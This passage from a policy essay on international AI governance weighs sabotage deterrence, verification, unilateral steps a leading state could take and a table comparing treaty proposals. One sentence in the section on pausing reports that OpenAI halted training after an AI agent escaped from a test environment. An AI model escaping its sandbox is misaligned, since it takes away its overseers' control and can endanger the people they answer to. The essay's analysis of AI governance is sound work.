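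Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack, which everyone can recognise, but sabotage would be a response to research. That makes it closer to the preventive war that some Americans wanted in the 1940s. A government would have to bomb buildings in a nuclear-armed country on uncertain evidence, and it might still fail to destroy the project if the owners had copied the model elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may discourage an open dash for superintelligence in a few huge data centres, but it is poorly suited to gradual progress spread over many sites. Small countries would also have no say in a conflict that could kill their people.

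Verification would make deterrence safer, since a country that can inspect its rival's data centres is less likely to attack them by mistake. An agreement can therefore complement the threat of sabotage. The threat might also give both governments a reason to negotiate, if they started before either believed a decisive advance was near.

### What a leader could do alone

A leading state can take some steps before there is an agreement, but it has to consider how much each one would help its rival.

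Publishing measurements of capability is one of the steps that would require the least sacrifice from a leading state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but competitors cannot learn how to build the model from a score. Kaplan released Anthropic's figures within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. This is a small example of reciprocity between competitors, though both companies are American and neither faced a threat to its survival.

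Independent evaluators could also be useful before any treaty exists. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for other companies. Foreign governments would gain more if the evaluators could report serious dangers directly to them, though the leading state would have to accept some risk of leaks.

Pausing development is a larger sacrifice. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". A short pause to fix a known fault is worthwhile whatever a rival does, because the company would otherwise be building on the fault. But the value of an indefinite national pause depends on what rivals do. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. After that, the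 United States would have less influence over the rules, and the danger would be much the same.

The leading state could set aside some data centres for running existing models and invite foreign observers to confirm that they are used only for that purpose. This resembles the 1945 idea of storing bomb material in bars, but would include the inspection that Bush and Groves postponed. The rival would gain no chips or models, and the leader could end the arrangement if the rival did nothing in return. The leader could begin with one site that does no military work, so that observers would learn little beyond how the site is used.

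The leader could then propose that both sides do the same, with the next exchange fixed in advance. Epoch AI puts the United States' share of computing power at 75 per cent and China's at 15, a ratio of five to one. If each set aside a tenth of its computing power, they would keep 67.5 and 13.5, and the ratio would not change. If each set aside 5 percentage points instead, they would keep 70 and 10, and the American advantage would grow to seven to one. Asking both for the same proportion is therefore the fairer opening offer, though China might reasonably ask the United States to contribute more.

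Disclosing dangers or letting outsiders check a claim generally helps a rival much less than slowing down unilaterally, though slowing down can at least be reversed. Sending a rival advanced chips or model weights helps it most and is the hardest to undo. A leading state that wants to act first should start with disclosure and inspection, and make larger concessions only in return for concessions from the rival.

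The table compares the main proposals, including some answers that follow from their terms although their supporters did not spell them out.

| Proposal | What the leader gives up, and when | What the rival reveals, and when | Who judges a violation | Who is ahead after a collapse | Who gets the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher draft | Training stronger models, once the limits take effect | Its chips and relevant research, in stages, as the leader does | A council led by the United States and China; each also checks for itself | Probably whoever has the most chips | All members keep existing AI for permitted uses |
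| Plan A | New training at the start; much of its lead later | Its compute at the start; its methods later | The two governments | Neither by much, since China would have caught up | Intended to be widespread |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Models beyond the first limit, from a date not yet set | Its capability scores, before each limit | Not specified | The leader, but by less than before | Mainly the companies and their users |
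| Amodei's slowdown | Some speed now; it keeps its chips | Safety information, if a later agreement requires it | American evaluators and regulators; nobody yet for China | The leader, unless it slows for too long | Mainly the United States and its partners |
| Intelsat-style project | Some control and income when partners join, and more later | Nothing if it stays outside | Members, by weighted vote | Probably the leader | Members |
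| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Control of the most dangerous AI, once a treaty takes effect | The same as the leader | An international authority | Depends on where the authority puts its laboratories | All members |
| Benefit sharing alone | Access, computing power or income, from the start | Nothing, unless the leader makes it a condition | The leader, unless a treaty names someone else | The leader | The countries that receive help |
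| Deterrence by sabotage | Any safe attempt at dominance, immediately | Whatever spies or agreed inspections find | Each state for itself | Whoever has more working data centres left | No provision for other countries |
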